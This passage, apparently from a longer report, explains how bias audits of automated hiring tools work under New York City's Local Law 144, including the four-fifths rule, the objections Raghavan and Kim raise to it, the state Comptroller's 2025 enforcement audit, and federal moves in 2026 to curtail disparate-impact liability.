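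The 2% exception removes some of this noise. If everyone had a 20% chance of acceptance, a group of 15 would have no acceptances about 3.5% of the time. But the exception, like the weighting in u, depends on a group's share of the data, so in an audit of 100,000 applicants the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people.

### Tools that give scores

Many tools score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these tools, the city's rules replace the acceptance rate with a scoring rate, the share of a category's members who score above the median of everyone in the data. This fixes the base rate at one half, apart from ties, regardless of what share of applicants the employer later accepts.

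Judged by its impact ratio, a tool can look much fairer at the median than at the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, so the impact ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the rates are 6.0% and 4.0%, and the ratio is 0.66. Unfairness falls from 0.02 to 0.005, so by that measure the tool looks fairer at the employer's cutoff.

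Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool. In New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, objected that the law defines the impact ratio but not the procedures that would make an audit adequate.

### Compliance with Local Law 144

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance,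 while the city had found one.

The instances are only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole city. But the difference between 17 and one suggests that a low number of complaints or penalties would not show that most employers comply.

A missing audit is also hard to interpret, because the employer may be breaking the law or may not use such a tool. In a release reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

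### Objections to the four-fifths rule

Raghavan and Kim object that software developers treat the four-fifths rule as a legal standard, which it has never been. A lawsuit over disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it, has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a hiring practice disproportionately screens out a protected group.
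2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less disparity.

The four-fifths rule applies only to the first step of a disparate-impact case, which is showing that a hiring practice has an adverse impact. At that step, courts rely mostly on tests of statistical significance, and a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to show adverse impact.

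The four-fifths ratio does not account for sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but at the smaller firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result. Even the larger firm's difference is not significant at the 5% level.

Audits need more data when base rates are low. By a standard formula, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 at the 5% significance level needs about 390 people per group if the rates are 50% and 40%, but about 35,000 if they are 1% and 0.8%.

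Raghavan and Kim are more worried about developers who use the ratio as a target while building a tool. A developer can get a tool to pass by adding well-qualified members of a disadvantaged group to the test data, which does nothing for real applicants. Even without such manipulation, a test result applies only to the people in the data, so a tool that passes in New York City may fail in Atlanta.

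Some tools don't have a clear pool of applicants. If a recruiting website recommends the ten best matches for a job, the developer could calculate acceptance rates among all the site's users, those in the same industry, or those with suitable qualifications, and each choice gives a different ratio.

Raghavan and Kim therefore want pre-deployment audits to also report how accurately the tool predicts job outcomes, whether it is equally accurate for each group, and whether the same score means the same thing in each group. They also argue that passing an audit should not protect an employer from later lawsuits, because immunity would reward manipulation.

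### The case for keeping a simple comparison

Raghavan and Kim would still keep comparisons of acceptance rates, both in court and as part of audits. These comparisons need only counts of applicants and acceptances in each group. Once a tool is in use, nobody can calculate its error rates for all applicants, because the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

Audits that compare acceptance rates avoid the problem of biased labels. A tool trained on a company's own discriminatory decisions will look accurate when it repeats them, but the comparison will still show the disparity, and the employer then has to justify it.

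Employers also have little reason to look for tools with smaller disparities unless they compare acceptance rates across groups. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in the size of these disparities.

These arguments support comparing acceptance rates, but they don't justify the specific cutoff of 0.8. The ratio itself is useful because anyone can calculate it and because it falls sharply when an employer excludes a group, even if few applicants are accepted overall. An auditor could use it to decide where to look more closely.

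### US policy in late 2026

The legal basis for these comparisons is now in dispute. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court barred an employer from requiring a high school diploma or an intelligence test that disadvantaged Black workers and wasn't significantly related to job performance. Such requirements were unlawful even if the employer hadn't intended to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote this rule, known as disparate impact, into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act.

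President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional.

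The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so employers face pressure to make race-based decisions to avoid liability. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. Raghavan and Kim likewise acknowledge that significance tests on enough data will flag trivial differences, so they want courts to consider the size of a difference too.

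The Office of Legal Counsel would narrow all three steps of a lawsuit. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, employers would need only a rational business purpose, and plaintiffs would have to prove that an alternative is equally effective. Statistics could still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. The opinion doesn't address age discrimination.

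The opinion doesn't change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private lawsuits and state-law claims remain possible.

Federal agencies have nevertheless begun to act on it. The Office of Personnel Management removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission had also given up disparate-impact cases by mid-August.

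The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's published timetable projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rescission would remove the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's guidance but would not bind other agencies.

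Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the existing law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain, and that civil rights law is one of the few ways to hold employers accountable. On this view, the central legal question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires.

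The EEOC also voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the EEO-1 report (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, *Time*). Companies with at least 100 employees have had to file the form since 1966. The EEOC says it doesn't need the data to enforce the law and that collecting them isn't worth the burden. New York City's audits use the form's race and sex categories, so if the EEOC abolishes it, the city may have to define the categories itself.
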